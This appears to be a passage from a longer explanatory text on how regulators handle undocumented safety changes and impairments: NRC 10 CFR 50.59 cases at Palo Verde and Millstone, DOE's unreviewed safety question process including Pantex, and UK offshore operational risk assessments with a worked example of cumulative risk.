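The pipes stayed that way until July 2004, when NRC inspectors found a similar problem at another plant, Waterford 3, and engineers there contacted Palo Verde.

Gregg Overbeck, the company's senior vice president for nuclear power, set out its defence in *Response to 10 CFR 50.59 Findings in NRC Special Inspection Report* (2005). He argued that the pipes had been empty in normal operation since the plant started up in 1985, because each quarterly valve test drained them, and that the 1992 revision changed only the route by which the test water drained. Operators had generally known that the pipes were empty and believed that the air would escape by itself when the pumps switched to the sump. He also argued that the sentence about filled pipes did not apply to the suction side of the pumps, because it was there to prevent water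 hammer, which occurs on the discharge side.

Some of this was right. NRC inspectors agreed that the company had never consistently kept the pipes full, and cited that as a separate design failure. If the valve tests emptied the pipe every quarter anyway, the revision probably left it empty for at most about three more months in each 18-month test cycle.

But Overbeck compared the revision with the actual plant, and the rule requires comparing it with the plant described in the safety report. The NRC reasoned that the old procedure had left the pipe full, as the report described, and the new one deliberately emptied it. The NRC also rejected the point about water hammer, because air on the suction side can cause a surge on the discharge side. The change request included a note that the valve tests emptied the pipe, and the NRC inspectors thought the reviewers should have asked then whether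 an empty pipe was acceptable.

The NRC concluded that the company should have evaluated the revision and obtained approval for it, and that failing to do so broke the 1992 rule and would also have broken the current one. Because the NRC rated the related design failure Yellow, the second most serious of four colours, it placed this violation at Level III. The NRC's letter and the attached notice both give the fine as $50,000, the base amount under the 1992 enforcement policy, although one record of the case gives both $50,000 and $55,000.

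The company could have avoided the fine with a more thorough response. It filled the pipes within days of finding the air, but by the time of the decision it had not checked whether staff had approved other changes to maintenance and test procedures without the required review.

### The control-room log of 30 July 2004

While dealing with the empty pipes, the company made a second mistake, this one involving an informal document. The NRC reconstructed it almost hour by hour in a special inspection.

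Design engineers recognised the problem on 27 July and spent two days looking for a document that would justify it. On the afternoon of 29 July, one of them filed a report that the air could disable the pumps. Plant procedures required him to tell the shift manager promptly, but he did not. His section leader did not tell the shift manager either, because he still expected to find a justification and knew how much trouble a false alarm would cause at three running reactors. The operators learned of the problem at about seven the next morning.

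Over that day the engineers worked out that the flow would push the air along the horizontal pipe rather than let it drift harmlessly back towards the sump. Properly calculating what would happen in the vertical section would have taken weeks, so they relied on a journal paper whose experiments used gravity-fed water in acrylic tubes no more than 89 millimetres wide. The plant pumps water through steel pipe 24 inches (about 610 millimetres) across. Nobody told the control room about these difficulties. Two shift managers later told inspectors that they would have declared the pumps inoperable if they had known what the engineers were finding.

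As a workaround, the engineers proposed that after an accident, before the pumps switched to the sump, operators would open a set of valves by hand to let water fill most of the empty pipe. That would leave an air pocket of 10 to 20 cubic feet, which the engineers judged harmless. At 6:45 that evening, after briefing the incoming crew, operators logged the pumps as operable. They cited the manual valve opening and a calculation showing that the remaining air would stay in place.

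The calculation did not exist. When inspectors asked for it, the company said that the log was wrong and that the conclusion rested on engineering judgement. The operators had relied on the calculation without asking to see it. The log entry also covered only the small air pocket that would remain after the workaround, so nobody had assessed whether the pumps would have worked with the pipe as the engineers found it.

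The company completed its screening under 10 CFR 50.59 at six the following evening, almost a day after the workaround took effect. It said that staff had discussed the rule beforehand and decided that no evaluation was necessary. On the form, the company answered no to the question of whether the change adversely affected how the plant performed or controlled a safety function. The inspectors disagreed because, according to the safety report, the systems switched over automatically, and under the industry's own guidance owners should treat replacing an automatic action with a manual one as adverse. They concluded that the company should have written an evaluation before it relied on the operators.

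The NRC clearly found that the company had used a log entry recording an operability decision in place of an evaluation. It rated the violation Level IV and issued no formal citation, because the arrangement lasted only a few days and the company had entered the problem in its corrective-action system.

The inspectors also objected that the company had not evaluated the remaining air pocket. Overbeck replied that the pocket was a defect the company meant to repair, and did repair by 4 August, so an operability determination was enough. The NRC withdrew this objection in April 2005 without giving reasons, but the result fits the 1997 guidance. The log entry contained two judgements, to accept the air pocket for a few days and to replace an automatic action with a manual one. Only the second needed an evaluation under the rule on changes.

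Beyond this, the public record is thin and contains no equally clear finding about a standing order or an operational decision memo. Under its 1996 policy, the NRC did not normally describe minor violations in inspection reports, and screening records generally stay at the plant, so the practice may well be more common than it appears from the published cases.

### Dominion and the line-outage system

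At Millstone Units 2 and 3, Dominion made a formal design change but still broke the rule. An automatic system called severe line outage detection could cut the plant's output to the grid when transmission lines failed, to protect the lines that brought power to the site. According to the NRC's *Millstone Power Station Units 2 and 3* (2015), the safety reports relied on this system to meet the agency's design requirement for outside power.

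The transmission company, Northeast Utilities, owned the system. After upgrades to the lines, Northeast Utilities and Dominion decided that the system was no longer necessary and removed it on 20 December 2012. Dominion had screened the removal and concluded that it did not need a full evaluation.

On 25 May 2014 both reactors tripped and lost outside power, which left them dependent on emergency supplies. The NRC found that either the missing system or a limit on the reactors' combined output would have protected both units. It estimated that, in such a loss of power, each unit had about a one in 100,000 chance of core damage.

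The screening was wrong because removing the system meant the plant no longer matched its safety report's description of outside power, which was enough on its own to require a full evaluation. The upgrade to the lines might have justified removing the system, but Dominion needed to make that case in the evaluation, where an engineer would have had to consider what happened when only one line was left.

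The NRC was less certain about whether Dominion needed approval. It wrote in its letter that prior approval was "likely" necessary, and found in the notice that the removal "may have" increased the likelihood of a power failure more than minimally, yet it still cited Dominion for not obtaining a licence amendment. That looks like a gap in the NRC's case, but Dominion had never written the evaluation that would have settled the question.

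The violation was again Level III. The NRC considered a $70,000 fine but proposed none, citing Dominion's corrective actions, its recent record and the technical difficulty of a permanent solution. Dominion had retrained staff, revised its procedures and given operators interim instructions that provided protection similar to that of the missing system. It still had to give the NRC a plan for bringing the plant and its safety reports back into compliance, and the two met in May 2015 to discuss a submission, according to NRC's *Pre-Submittal Meeting with Dominion* (2015).

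The size of a fine is a poor guide to how dangerous the change was. The NRC fined Palo Verde's owner more than Dominion, even though Palo Verde's pipes were never needed in an accident and Dominion's removal contributed to a loss of power. This was largely because the NRC thought Dominion had responded better.

### Which facts decided the cases

The only thing all the violations of the change rule had in common was a conflict with the safety report. The conflict had to be with a specific detail in the report, such as a waiting time, a filled pipe or an automatic action. Where the NRC found only a word that suggested a conflict, such as "emergency" for Millstone's transfers, it allowed the practice.

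A violation's duration affected how seriously the NRC treated it more than whether there was one. The Palo Verde workaround needed an evaluation on its first evening, and its short duration only kept the severity low. At Millstone Unit 1, duration led the NRC to treat the violation more seriously. The NRC had dealt with the early transfers in 1994 without a formal citation, but it reopened the matter and cited the owner after learning how many outages were involved.

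The deciding issue in the Palo Verde log case was reliance on people. In Information Notice 97-78, the NRC had already warned owners that they often replaced automatic actions with manual ones without enough thought about human performance, and that some had faced enforcement for it. Even so, in February 2015 the NRC accepted Dominion's interim instructions to operators as a prompt response to the loss of an automatic system.

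The document's title made no difference to the NRC, which found violations in an unwritten practice, a formal change request, a log entry and a completed screening form. Good intentions did not excuse skipping the review either. When Palo Verde's staff finally filled the empty pipes, they also had to flood part of the sump to keep the water in, and they did so without first screening the flooding. The NRC accepted that the flooding did not harm the emergency cooling but still cited the missing evaluation.

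## US Department of Energy sites and newly found gaps in safety analysis

When engineers at Palo Verde found air in the emergency cooling pipes, the NRC applied its rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, to their workaround but in the end not to the remaining air. At DOE's nuclear sites, a discovery like that is enough to start a formal review under a different rule, 10 CFR 830.203. If a contractor running one of these sites learns that its safety analysis may be wrong, it has to make the facility safe, tell DOE and evaluate the problem, even if no one plans to change anything.

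### The unreviewed safety question

The rule covers facilities in DOE's Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3. Each has a documented safety analysis, which does the job of a reactor's safety report, and technical safety requirements, which set its operating limits. The contractor may change the facility or its procedures without asking DOE unless the change involves an *unreviewed safety question*. The current definition, which DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) reproduces, has three parts. Such a question exists if:

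1. the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the analysis covers could increase;
2. a different type of accident or malfunction could occur; or
3. the analysis "may not be bounding or may be otherwise inadequate".

An analysis is bounding if the cases it works through are at least as bad as anything the facility could really produce.

Contractors must apply the process to changes in the facility or procedures that the analysis describes, to tests and experiments that it doesn't describe, and to potential inadequacies in the analysis. The rule explicitly covers temporary changes as well as permanent ones, so an order isn't exempt just because it lasts only one night.

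As at reactors, the contractor may first screen a proposal by comparing it with the text, figures and tables of the safety analysis. If the proposal changes something described there, a qualified reviewer answers six questions. Could the change make an accident that the analysis covers more likely, or its consequences worse? Could it do either for a malfunction of equipment important to safety? Could it create a different type of accident, or a different type of malfunction? If any answer is yes, the contractor needs DOE's approval before making the change. As under the NRC's rule, a yes doesn't mean that the change is unsafe.

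Any departure from the technical safety requirements, even a temporary one, also needs DOE's approval, without going through the six questions. A shift manager therefore has no authority to write an order that relaxes one of these requirements. If a change is acceptable only with a new safeguard that the safety analysis would have to rely on, DOE wants to check that the safeguard is adequate.

The rule's test is whether a probability or consequence "could be increased", which is close to the strict wording that the NRC gave up in 1999. DOE's guide softens this to a "discernible" increase. Most DOE safety analyses sort accidents into broad bands, such as "unlikely" or "extremely unlikely", and a move from one band to the next counts as discernible. Exposing a safety interlock to a harsher environment than its makers qualified it for also counts, even if the band stays the same. The guide isn't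 binding, so its test has less legal weight than the NRC's "minimal" increase, which is in the NRC's rule. The guide's test gains some standing when DOE approves a contractor's procedure for the process, as DOE must do before the contractor can use that procedure.

### Revisions to the rule and the guidance

An older definition, in DOE's *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)*, also included a test of whether "a margin of safety could be reduced". The present definition omits this test, so a contractor that reduces a margin has to ask DOE only if the reduction also meets one of the other tests. DOE last amended the process in *Nuclear Safety Management*, a final rule that took effect on 18 November 2020 and that DOE presented as making operations more efficient while keeping safety performance robust.

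DOE has been rewriting much of its rulebook since 2025, but this process appears unchanged. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating*, issued in May 2026, attached conditional expiry dates to regulations in 29 parts of the rulebook, but Part 830 is not one of them. The eCFR listed a neighbouring section of Part 830, *DOE approval of safety basis*, as in force on 4 June 2026.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal body that advises DOE on safety at its defence sites, has had some difficulty following these revisions. DNFSB's *Annual Directives Letter* (2026) mentions a plan to revise the separate rule on radiation protection but no change to 10 CFR 830.203, and reports that work on a new DOE order on the nuclear safety basis had "slowed to a halt". A list from DNFSB (2025) includes a proposal, due on 1 September 2025, to bring DOE's standard for assigning hazard categories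 into Part 830, which could affect which facilities the rule covers. In July 2026, DNFSB complained in its *Report to Congress on Denials* (2026) that DOE had not let it see large numbers of draft directives and regulations, so DOE could be working on a revision that the Board has not seen.

The guidance under the rule is changing faster than the rule itself. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in a first phase, released by 13 August 2026. In February, before that release, a DNFSB list still showed the 2022 guide as the latest edition.

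### Potential inadequacy of the safety analysis

The third part of the definition applies when someone learns of a possible problem with the safety analysis. A worker may find equipment that doesn't match the analysis, an incident may unfold differently than the analysts expected, or an engineer may discover an error or hear of one from an outsider. DOE gives the example of an analysis that counts three pumps in a facility that has only two. A *potential* inadequacy is enough, so the contractor doesn't have to prove that the analysis is wrong.

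Broken equipment doesn't always count as a potential inadequacy in the safety analysis. If the analysis already assumes that a pump may fail in a certain way, and it does, the contractor repairs the pump and the analysis still holds. But if the pump can no longer perform its safety function for a reason the analysis didn't assume, such as unexpectedly fast ageing, DOE expects the contractor to declare a potential inadequacy.

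The main difference from the NRC's approach is that a DOE contractor may have to put a defect itself through the six questions. The NRC doesn't apply its rule on changes to a defect that the owner means to repair. If Palo Verde had been a DOE site, its engineers would probably have had to answer the six questions about the air in the pipes, because the safety analysis assumed that the pipes were full.

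### From an engineer's email to an evaluation

In an invented example, workers at a DOE site repackage plutonium-contaminated waste in a building with sprinklers. An engineer preparing a maintenance job counts six sprinkler heads in a storage room, but the safety analysis lists eight. On Tuesday afternoon she emails the shift manager that six are probably enough and that she will run the calculation next week. She advises keeping fuelled vehicles out of the room until then. He turns her advice about vehicles into a timely order for the night crew, effective "until further notice".

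Her email is the first record that the safety analysis may not match the building. It is also a kind of safety evaluation, because "probably enough" is a judgement that work can continue. DOE wants the investigation to start when "facility management" has information suggesting a gap in the analysis. A message between two engineers might not count as management having that information, but a message to the shift manager probably does.

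The contractor may first check that the gap is real. The engineer can recount the heads and make sure she has the current edition of the analysis. If the numbers still differ, the contractor should declare a potential inadequacy. It then has four duties, listed in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, which reproduces the rule. DOE recommends that contractors carry them out in order, but the rule doesn't require it.

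The contractor first puts the facility in a safe condition, or keeps it there. It chooses the restrictions, and DOE expects them to be conservative. In the storage room, it might stop work or post someone to watch for fire. Operators must also decide whether the sprinklers still meet the technical safety requirements, and follow the prescribed remedy if they don't.

It then notifies DOE. An email can be enough if it reaches the right people, including the head of the field office, and states the restrictions clearly. DOE doesn't have to approve the restrictions but may order others.

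The contractor must next determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question. A reviewer treats the discrepancy as a proposal to go from eight sprinkler heads to six, and asks the six questions about that change. If every answer is no, the contractor could have approved six heads on its own authority, and DOE accepts that as resolving the discrepancy. The contractor must report the result either way. DOE recommends a limit of seven calendar days from the declaration.

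Finally, before lifting any restriction, the contractor submits an evaluation of the safety of the situation. The evaluation describes the discovery, the restrictions, any further analysis and the plan for fixing the problem. DOE must approve it if the reviewer answered yes to any question. In that case DOE also recommends submission within 30 days, unless the facility is already in an operating mode where the problem poses no hazard. If every answer was no, DOE sets no time limit and doesn't need to approve the evaluation.

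If the contractor can't resolve the question within about a month and has a strong reason to keep working, it may ask DOE to approve a justification for continued operation. At reactors, this term has covered several kinds of paperwork, but DOE uses it for a request for temporary permission, with its own safeguards and a defined end. The justification should not run for more than 12 months, and a contractor can't use one to get planned work approved or to revive a change that DOE has already refused.

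### What DOE's guidance means for timely orders

The *Good Practices* chapter of DOE's 1993 guide to timely orders recommended them for communicating "short-term information" about running a facility. DOE's guide to the unreviewed safety question process doesn't mention timely orders, and the 2026 order on conduct of operations doesn't link them to unreviewed safety questions either. But DOE requires practices for promptly telling operating staff and supervisors about abnormalities, and for controlling temporary modifications to equipment. Both requirements apply to the sprinklers, because the night crew should know why vehicles have to stay out.

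Whether an order needs review depends mostly on how DOE defines a procedure. DOE's definition covers written directions that define or control facility work of a kind described in the safety analysis, including how operators run equipment and how fast they must respond. It usually excludes checklists, logbooks and data sheets, unless they can affect how safety equipment performs. An order to record a temperature every hour would normally not need review, but an order to start a safety fan by hand would if the safety analysis describes an automatic start.

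DOE also excludes cases where a worker departs from the written instructions on their own. An operator who skips a step this way has made an error, but an order to skip the step changes the procedure.

DOE advises contractors to identify every reasonable way someone could change a facility and to connect each one to the review process. Timely orders surely belong on that list. If a contractor covers design changes, work packages and procedure revisions but omits timely orders, someone could use an order to change the facility without review.

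Nobody can tell whether the vehicle order is just a sensible precaution or a new safeguard until the engineer has done her calculation. If six sprinkler heads are enough only when no fuelled vehicle is in the room, the building now depends on the order for its safety, and DOE would probably have to approve the order before the contractor could rely on it permanently.

The declaration also affects who can cancel the order. On Tuesday night, before the declaration, the shift manager can withdraw the order with a signature. Once the contractor declares a potential inadequacy and adopts the order as one of its restrictions, the contractor must send DOE an evaluation before anyone lets the vehicles back in.

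An investigator would also have more records to work with at a DOE site than at a reactor. DOE expects contractors to keep both their screening decisions and their full determinations until a facility no longer falls within the three hazard categories. Contractors may omit screened-out items from the yearly summary they send to DOE. The site should still have records of those items, but it would have none for an order that never reached a screener.

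### How long a contractor may study a suspicion

The rule has no deadline for declaring a potential inadequacy. The four duties begin when the contractor "discovers or is made aware of" one, and people can disagree about when that is. On a strict reading, the engineer's email made the contractor aware on Tuesday afternoon. On a looser reading, the contractor became aware after her calculation the following week.

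DOE takes a position between the two. A contractor may take "hours or days but not weeks" to investigate, and its procedure should allow no more than seven calendar days, though DOE can grant more in a particular case. If the gap is obvious, the contractor should declare it at once. *Best Practices in Support of Implementing the revised DOE USQ Guide*, from the DOE contractors' group EFCOG, described the guide's previous edition as making "significant changes" to how contractors handle potential inadequacies, with nuances to consider when revising local procedures.

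The argument for allowing some time is that many suspicions turn out to be wrong. An engineer may have misread a drawing, or a colleague may have passed on an unchecked opinion. Each declaration brings restrictions and takes several people away from other work. DOE considers a premature decision bad for both safety and the site's mission.

The contractor has to make the facility safe only once it declares a potential inadequacy in the safety analysis. While it is still investigating, it decides whether to add temporary controls, so a facility could run for a week with a suspected gap and no added protection. The people investigating may also have reasons to hope that nothing is wrong. DOE tries to ease this pressure by telling its staff not to treat the evaluation of a potential inadequacy as a sign of poor performance, but it warns that failing to evaluate one properly could be one.

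How the contractor uses the time probably matters more than the number of days. DOE wants the initial check to cover only whether the analysis may be inadequate, without extensive work on how inadequate it is or which safeguards would compensate. Recounting the sprinkler heads is part of that check, but calculating whether six are enough is not, so the engineer's plan to wait until next week is wrong even if she finishes within seven days. The Palo Verde engineers' two-day search for a justification would have been well within DOE's limit, but they already had good reason to think the analysis was wrong.

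Large studies are harder to fit into these limits. DOE does not ask contractors to consider a potential inadequacy merely because a new requirement or a better method of analysis gives different results. Otherwise, every improvement in method might stop work somewhere. But a contractor could leave a real problem inside an upgrade project for months. Asked about updated earthquake studies, DOE answered that a contractor must follow the four steps once it determines that the increased hazard may exceed what the analysis covers, though the contractor still decides when it has made that determination.

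When an audit raises many concerns at once, even seven days may be too short to sort them. DOE then advises the contractor to consult the department without delay and agree on a schedule. If there is an imminent hazard, however, the four steps apply immediately.

### Pantex

Pantex, in Texas, is the only US plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. In February 2019, DNFSB concluded in *Recommendation 2019-01* that parts of the plant's safety basis did not meet DOE's nuclear safety rules. It found that some hazards could have severe consequences but lacked adequate controls. For some of these hazards, controls may have existed, but the documents did not link them to the hazard. Others had controls too weak to rely on.

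DNFSB also found deficiencies in how Pantex kept its safety basis up to date, including its yearly updates, its handling of unreviewed safety questions and its justifications for continued operation. Each of these should have helped to reveal or close gaps in the analysis. The conclusions concern the process as a whole rather than a single ignored email or order, so they can't show how long any one warning went unanswered.

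One subject of the recommendation, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019), was "falling-technician accidents". A review process triggered only by proposed changes would miss this hazard, because a technician's fall during work on a weapon isn't a proposed change. The discovery trigger can catch it if someone notices that the analysis doesn't deal with it adequately and the contractor treats that observation as a reason to act.

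Part of the disagreement was over long-standing practices at Pantex that differed from DOE's guidance, specifically how the plant structured its procedure for unreviewed safety questions and how long some justifications stayed in effect. The guidance isn't binding, so a contractor can depart from it without necessarily breaking the rule. But a justification that lasts for years lets the plant operate outside its approved analysis for that long, under safeguards that DOE accepted as temporary.

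DNFSB disputed DOE's response. The *DNFSB 2019-1 Implementation Plan*, from NNSA, the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons, records that DOE accepted the recommendation on 16 April 2019. DNFSB reaffirmed the recommendation, saying it was still unclear what DOE would do. By December, Exchange Monitor reported, DNFSB was complaining that NNSA had claimed to accept the recommendations while rejecting some of them. McConnell, an NNSA official who had once been DNFSB's representative at Pantex, replied that NNSA had accepted the recommendation and that the plan was "a good-faith effort".

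In July 2026, DNFSB told Congress that problems getting access from DOE had prevented it from reviewing electrical testers that Pantex relies on to protect nuclear explosive devices from stray electrical energy.

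## UK offshore platforms and risk assessments for impaired equipment

When an oil or gas operator finds a broken safeguard on a platform in UK waters, it usually deals with the problem by writing an *operational risk assessment*, in which it explains why the platform can keep running for now and what the crew will do to make up for the fault. The regulator may not see the assessment until an inspector asks for it, whereas a DOE contractor that declares a gap in its safety analysis has to tell the department.

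The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates offshore safety, and each platform operates under a safety case that HSE has accepted. Most operational risk assessments concern *safety-critical elements*. *Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea* (Jamieson and Yasinskiy, 2023) defines these as parts of the plant whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one or limit its effects. Each element has a performance standard that sets out what it must do, such as how quickly a valve must close.

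In an invented example, a technician on a gas platform tests the eight gas detectors in the compressor module and finds that three don't work. The detectors are meant to cut the power to the module when gas escapes, so that electrical equipment can't ignite the gas. Replacements will take three weeks to arrive. The operator wants to keep the compressor running and have a technician patrol the module with a portable detector.

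### What the assessment has to cover

According to Jamieson and Yasinskiy of the consultancy Salus Technical, an operator needs an assessment if it intends to run safety-critical equipment outside its normal operating envelope, or with control devices that don't work as designed. The most common reason is an impaired safety-critical element. Changes in staffing or organisation that may compromise safe operation also count, so the departure of an experienced control-room operator might require an assessment even if all the equipment works.

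The industry's first guidance on these assessments dates from January 2012, according to HSE's resource list *Offshore oil and gas*. The trade body Oil & Gas UK, now Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), spent six months developing it with platform managers, safety engineers and technical authorities, the trade publication Energy Voice reported. The guidance treated the assessment as only one part of the response to an impairment. OEUK's current guidance covers controls that have lost "some or all of their functionality", so an operator still has to do the assessment when five of eight detectors work.

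The inspection guides HSE uses to judge operators cover operational risk assessment. Jamieson and Yasinskiy list the success criteria that accompany HSE's findings. An operator's procedure should say when staff must write an assessment, which impairments trigger one, how to assess the risk, who approves the result, how to track the resulting actions to completion, and how to assess cumulative risk. Each assessment should state how long the temporary measures may last, when the operator must fix the fault, and how urgent the repair is.

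The risk assessment for the detectors needs to describe the technician's patrol in enough detail for someone else to check it. It should state how often he walks through the module, what gas reading makes him raise the alarm, and who cuts the power when he does. The operator also has to explain why a visit every half hour can replace continuous detection.

### Approval, time limits and escalation

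The criteria leave the choice of signatory and any maximum number of days to the operator. The operator's procedure should still define the roles and involve an onshore technical authority, an engineer responsible for the standards of a particular type of equipment. This makes it harder for one person to accept a risk alone. The platform manager knows the weather, the crew and the state of the module but also has a production target, while the onshore engineer is more likely to know what the detectors were designed to catch.

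The time limit on a risk assessment should depend on the risk. Jamieson and Yasinskiy report that HSE inspectors found operators basing it on how long the repair would take. On the invented platform, the assessment would be valid for three weeks because the supplier needs that long. If the supplier then asked for nine weeks, the limit would become nine weeks, although nobody had decided that nine weeks of patrols was acceptable.

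The chance of a leak during the impairment grows with every week, even if a single day of the patrol is no more dangerous in the ninth week than in the first. Technicians on a repetitive round also become less attentive, and other equipment may fail in the meantime. A limit of, say, seven days would force the operator to reassess these risks before continuing.

The operator's procedure also has to specify when to escalate a decision to someone more senior. Sensible triggers would include a request to extend the limit, a temporary measure that the crew can't keep up, and a second impairment affecting the same hazard. Escalation can lead to a shutdown. *Operational Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, tells operators to consider stopping an activity when its controls don't meet their performance standards.

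### Temporary impairment or material change

HSE becomes directly involved if the operator makes a *material change* to the safety case. Under regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), such a revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator must submit it at least three months ahead, or six weeks for a combined operation, unless the regulator specifies a shorter period. Moving a production platform to a new location or converting it to another use always counts as a material change, but a well operation never does.

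For everything else, the operator has to apply a general test. HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011), written under the previous regulations, describes a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which HSE accepted the original safety case. Such changes deserve a reappraisal of the risk controls "whether or not they require the adjustment of measures to be taken". A change can therefore be material even if the existing controls turn out to be good enough.

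A change may affect major accident risk directly, as when an operator increases the amount of oil or gas on board, or indirectly, as when a new owner brings in a different management system. OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* quotes HSE's guide to the 2015 regulations. The guide keeps the same basic test and includes operational management changes "of sufficient significance" as well as physical ones.

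The operator makes the first decision but has nothing like the NRC's eight criteria to apply. HSE issued its 2011 sheet because some operators were still having difficulty with the test. OEUK's guidance grades examples as "Yes", "Likely", "Possible", "Unlikely" or "No", and lists facts that could change each answer. This approach is more flexible than the US rule, but two operators could more easily reach different answers about the same change.

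Read literally, the 2011 sheet would make many temporary arrangements material. Its examples of direct effects include "modifications or repairs" to equipment and "new operational risk controls", and the technician's patrol is a new operational risk control. But HSE was describing revisions to a safety case, and instead of revising its safety case, an operator waiting for new detectors wants to return the platform to the condition the safety case already describes.

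The three-month period also shows why operators need a separate process for breakdowns. If every failed detector required an accepted revision, the operator would have to shut down the compressor or run it without permission. Either way, the new detectors would be working before HSE finished its review. HSE could specify a shorter period, but it would still be reviewing faults that operators were about to fix.

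If the operator instead decides to rely on patrols permanently, it is changing how the platform controls the risk of an explosion, and it probably needs HSE's acceptance first. It is less clear whether an operator needs acceptance if it keeps renewing the assessment without deciding to abandon the detectors. Regulation 24 has no exemption for temporary changes, but it also sets no time limit after which an impairment counts as a change. As with slow repairs at US reactors, much depends on whether an inspector notices. HSE can challenge an operator's view that a change isn't material, call in the safety case for inspection at any time and direct the operator to revise it.

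For Australian platforms, NOPSEMA says more directly that an operator running with impaired controls and without adequate extra ones may already be operating contrary to its safety case. Under that approach, an inspector can ask on the first day whether the patrol is good enough, without having to decide when a temporary arrangement became permanent.

### How separate impairments add up

An operator can write a sound assessment for each impairment and still end up with a dangerous platform. The trade body Oil & Gas UK gave this as a reason for publishing guidelines on cumulative risk. *Managing cumulative risk*, from the Aberdeen and Grampian Chamber of Commerce, reported the body's concern that minor deviations that each carry a small risk could together significantly change the overall risk.

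Suppose two more things go wrong on the gas platform while the detectors are out. The blowdown valve, which releases the module's gas to the flare so that a fire runs out of fuel, stops opening automatically. Then a pump fails in the deluge system, which sprays water on the wall between the module and the crew's accommodation. A fire breaks through the wall only if all three barriers fail. The operator writes a separate assessment for each impairment. The numbers in this example are invented.

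| Barrier | Temporary measure | Chance of failure when intact | Chance of failure when impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | Technician patrols with a portable detector | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Blowdown valve | Technician opens the valve by hand | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Deluge | Technician sets up a portable water cannon | 1 in 10 | 2 in 5 |

Assume the module has one serious gas leak every ten years and the barriers fail independently. With all three barriers intact, the yearly chance of a fire reaching the accommodation is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 40,000. Each impairment makes one barrier four times as likely to fail, which raises the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000 if the other two barriers are unimpaired. That is below the operator's limit of 1 in 5,000 for temporary operation, so each assessment passes.

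Any two impairments raise the chance to 1 in 2,500, which is over the limit. All three raise it to 1 in 625, or 64 times the original figure. The arithmetic in each assessment is correct, but each author relied on the safety case, which describes the other two barriers as intact.

To see the whole increase in risk, someone has to compare the platform as it now is, with every fault included, with the platform in the safety case. Comparing it with its condition the day before leaves out the earlier increases. Whoever writes the third assessment would find that the deluge fault makes the risk four times worse, just as the valve fault did the previous week, and might conclude that the operator had already accepted an increase of that size.

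Even 1 in 625 is too optimistic, because all three temporary measures use the same technician. He can't patrol the module, open the valve and set up the water cannon at once. Suppose he manages only the patrol, and that without him the valve fails half the time and the deluge fails four times in five. The yearly chance is then 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 4/5, or 1 in 125. An operator that multiplied the numbers in its three assessments would miss this. It would be more likely to catch the problem if it listed the people each assessment relies on and checked for repeated names.

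These are yearly figures, and the impairments will last only three weeks. The chance of a fire reaching the accommodation in that time is only about 1 in 2,200, but that equals the risk the crew would face in about 18 years on the intact platform. To get back under its own limit, the operator would have to restore two of the three barriers or stop the compressor.

Real platforms rarely have figures this simple. Barriers often share a power supply or control system, and few operators could say with confidence that a patrol fails one time in five. OEUK's guidelines suggest several methods because different cumulative problems may need different ones. The guidelines are meant to help platform, operations and asset managers decide what to do when several deviations exist together. OEUK says operators must be able to show the regulator how they manage cumulative risk. Even without reliable numbers,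 a drawing with the three impaired barriers marked on it would show a manager that no barrier between the compressor and the accommodation was fully working.

The guidelines also assume that the operator already manages each deviation through its own risk assessment or the process for overdue maintenance. A fault that nobody has recorded won't appear on the drawing. Overdue maintenance is a likely source of such faults, because a valve that has missed its test may have failed without anyone knowing. On Gryphon, a floating production vessel north-east of Aberdeen, the backlog of safety-critical and environmentally critical maintenance grew from 7,000 man-hours in October 2020 to more than 11,000 in September 2021, according to The Press and Journal's *HSE slams TotalEnergies over fire and explosion risk on Gryphon FPSO*. HSE cited the increase in an improvement notice, which requires a company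 to fix a problem by a deadline.

It is hard to say whether three impairments together amount to a material change. In 2011, HSE explained the test as whether a change merits a reappraisal of the risk controls, and three impairments surely do. But if the operator will repair everything within three weeks, a three-month submission won't protect anyone, and the urgent decision is whether to shut down the compressor. The combination matters more for the test when the faults persist, because the operator then relies for months on a set of controls that HSE never reviewed.

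### Balmoral, Shearwater and the inspection letters

In March 2019, HSE inspected Premier Oil's Balmoral platform in the North Sea and then served an improvement notice. According to Energy Voice's *HSE scolds Premier Oil over inadequate explosion procedures on Balmoral* (2019), HSE wrote in the notice that operational risk assessments "had not been carried out" for several months and that Premier had missed its quarterly reviews. HSE concluded that the company had not taken appropriate measures to prevent fire and explosion. Premier said it operated all its assets safely and responsibly, and that it had updated the procedures and was reviewing them before putting them into practice.

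HSE treated the missing assessments as part of a failure to control the hazard, and the reported findings don't mention an accident. HSE served a separate prohibition notice that March because the platform's flare was releasing unburned gas, which could have accumulated and exploded. Energy Voice doesn't say whether any of the missing assessments concerned the flare.

HSE found fault with how Shell wrote and approved risk assessments on its Shearwater platform. After an inspection in April 2023, HSE served an improvement notice in May and gave Shell until 22 August to comply. Energy Voice (2023) reported that the assessments did not clearly define their mitigations, residual risk or findings, and that approvals had not always followed the escalation procedure. Shell also lacked an "effective procedural loop" to ensure that staff reassessed the risk after significant changes. HSE had found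 similar problems there during an inspection in August 2022. Shell said it was working to address the requirements.

An operator can also get the content of a risk assessment wrong. After corrosion at a weld caused a gas leak on One-Dyas's Sean platform, HSE found that the company had not documented a "suitable and sufficient assessment of all possible risks" from the corrosion, according to Energy Voice's *Southern North Sea gas leak lands One-Dyas in hot water*.

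These problems appear not to have been unusual. Jamieson and Yasinskiy analysed 147 inspection letters from HSE to 56 companies and counted 1,062 non-compliances across 18 inspection topics. In recurring cases, operators had no assessment for degraded safety-critical equipment, even though their own procedures required one. In other cases, they had written assessments but not carried out the measures in them. Some had no criteria for deciding when to assess cumulative risk or who should approve the result, and some gave staff no formal training in the procedure.

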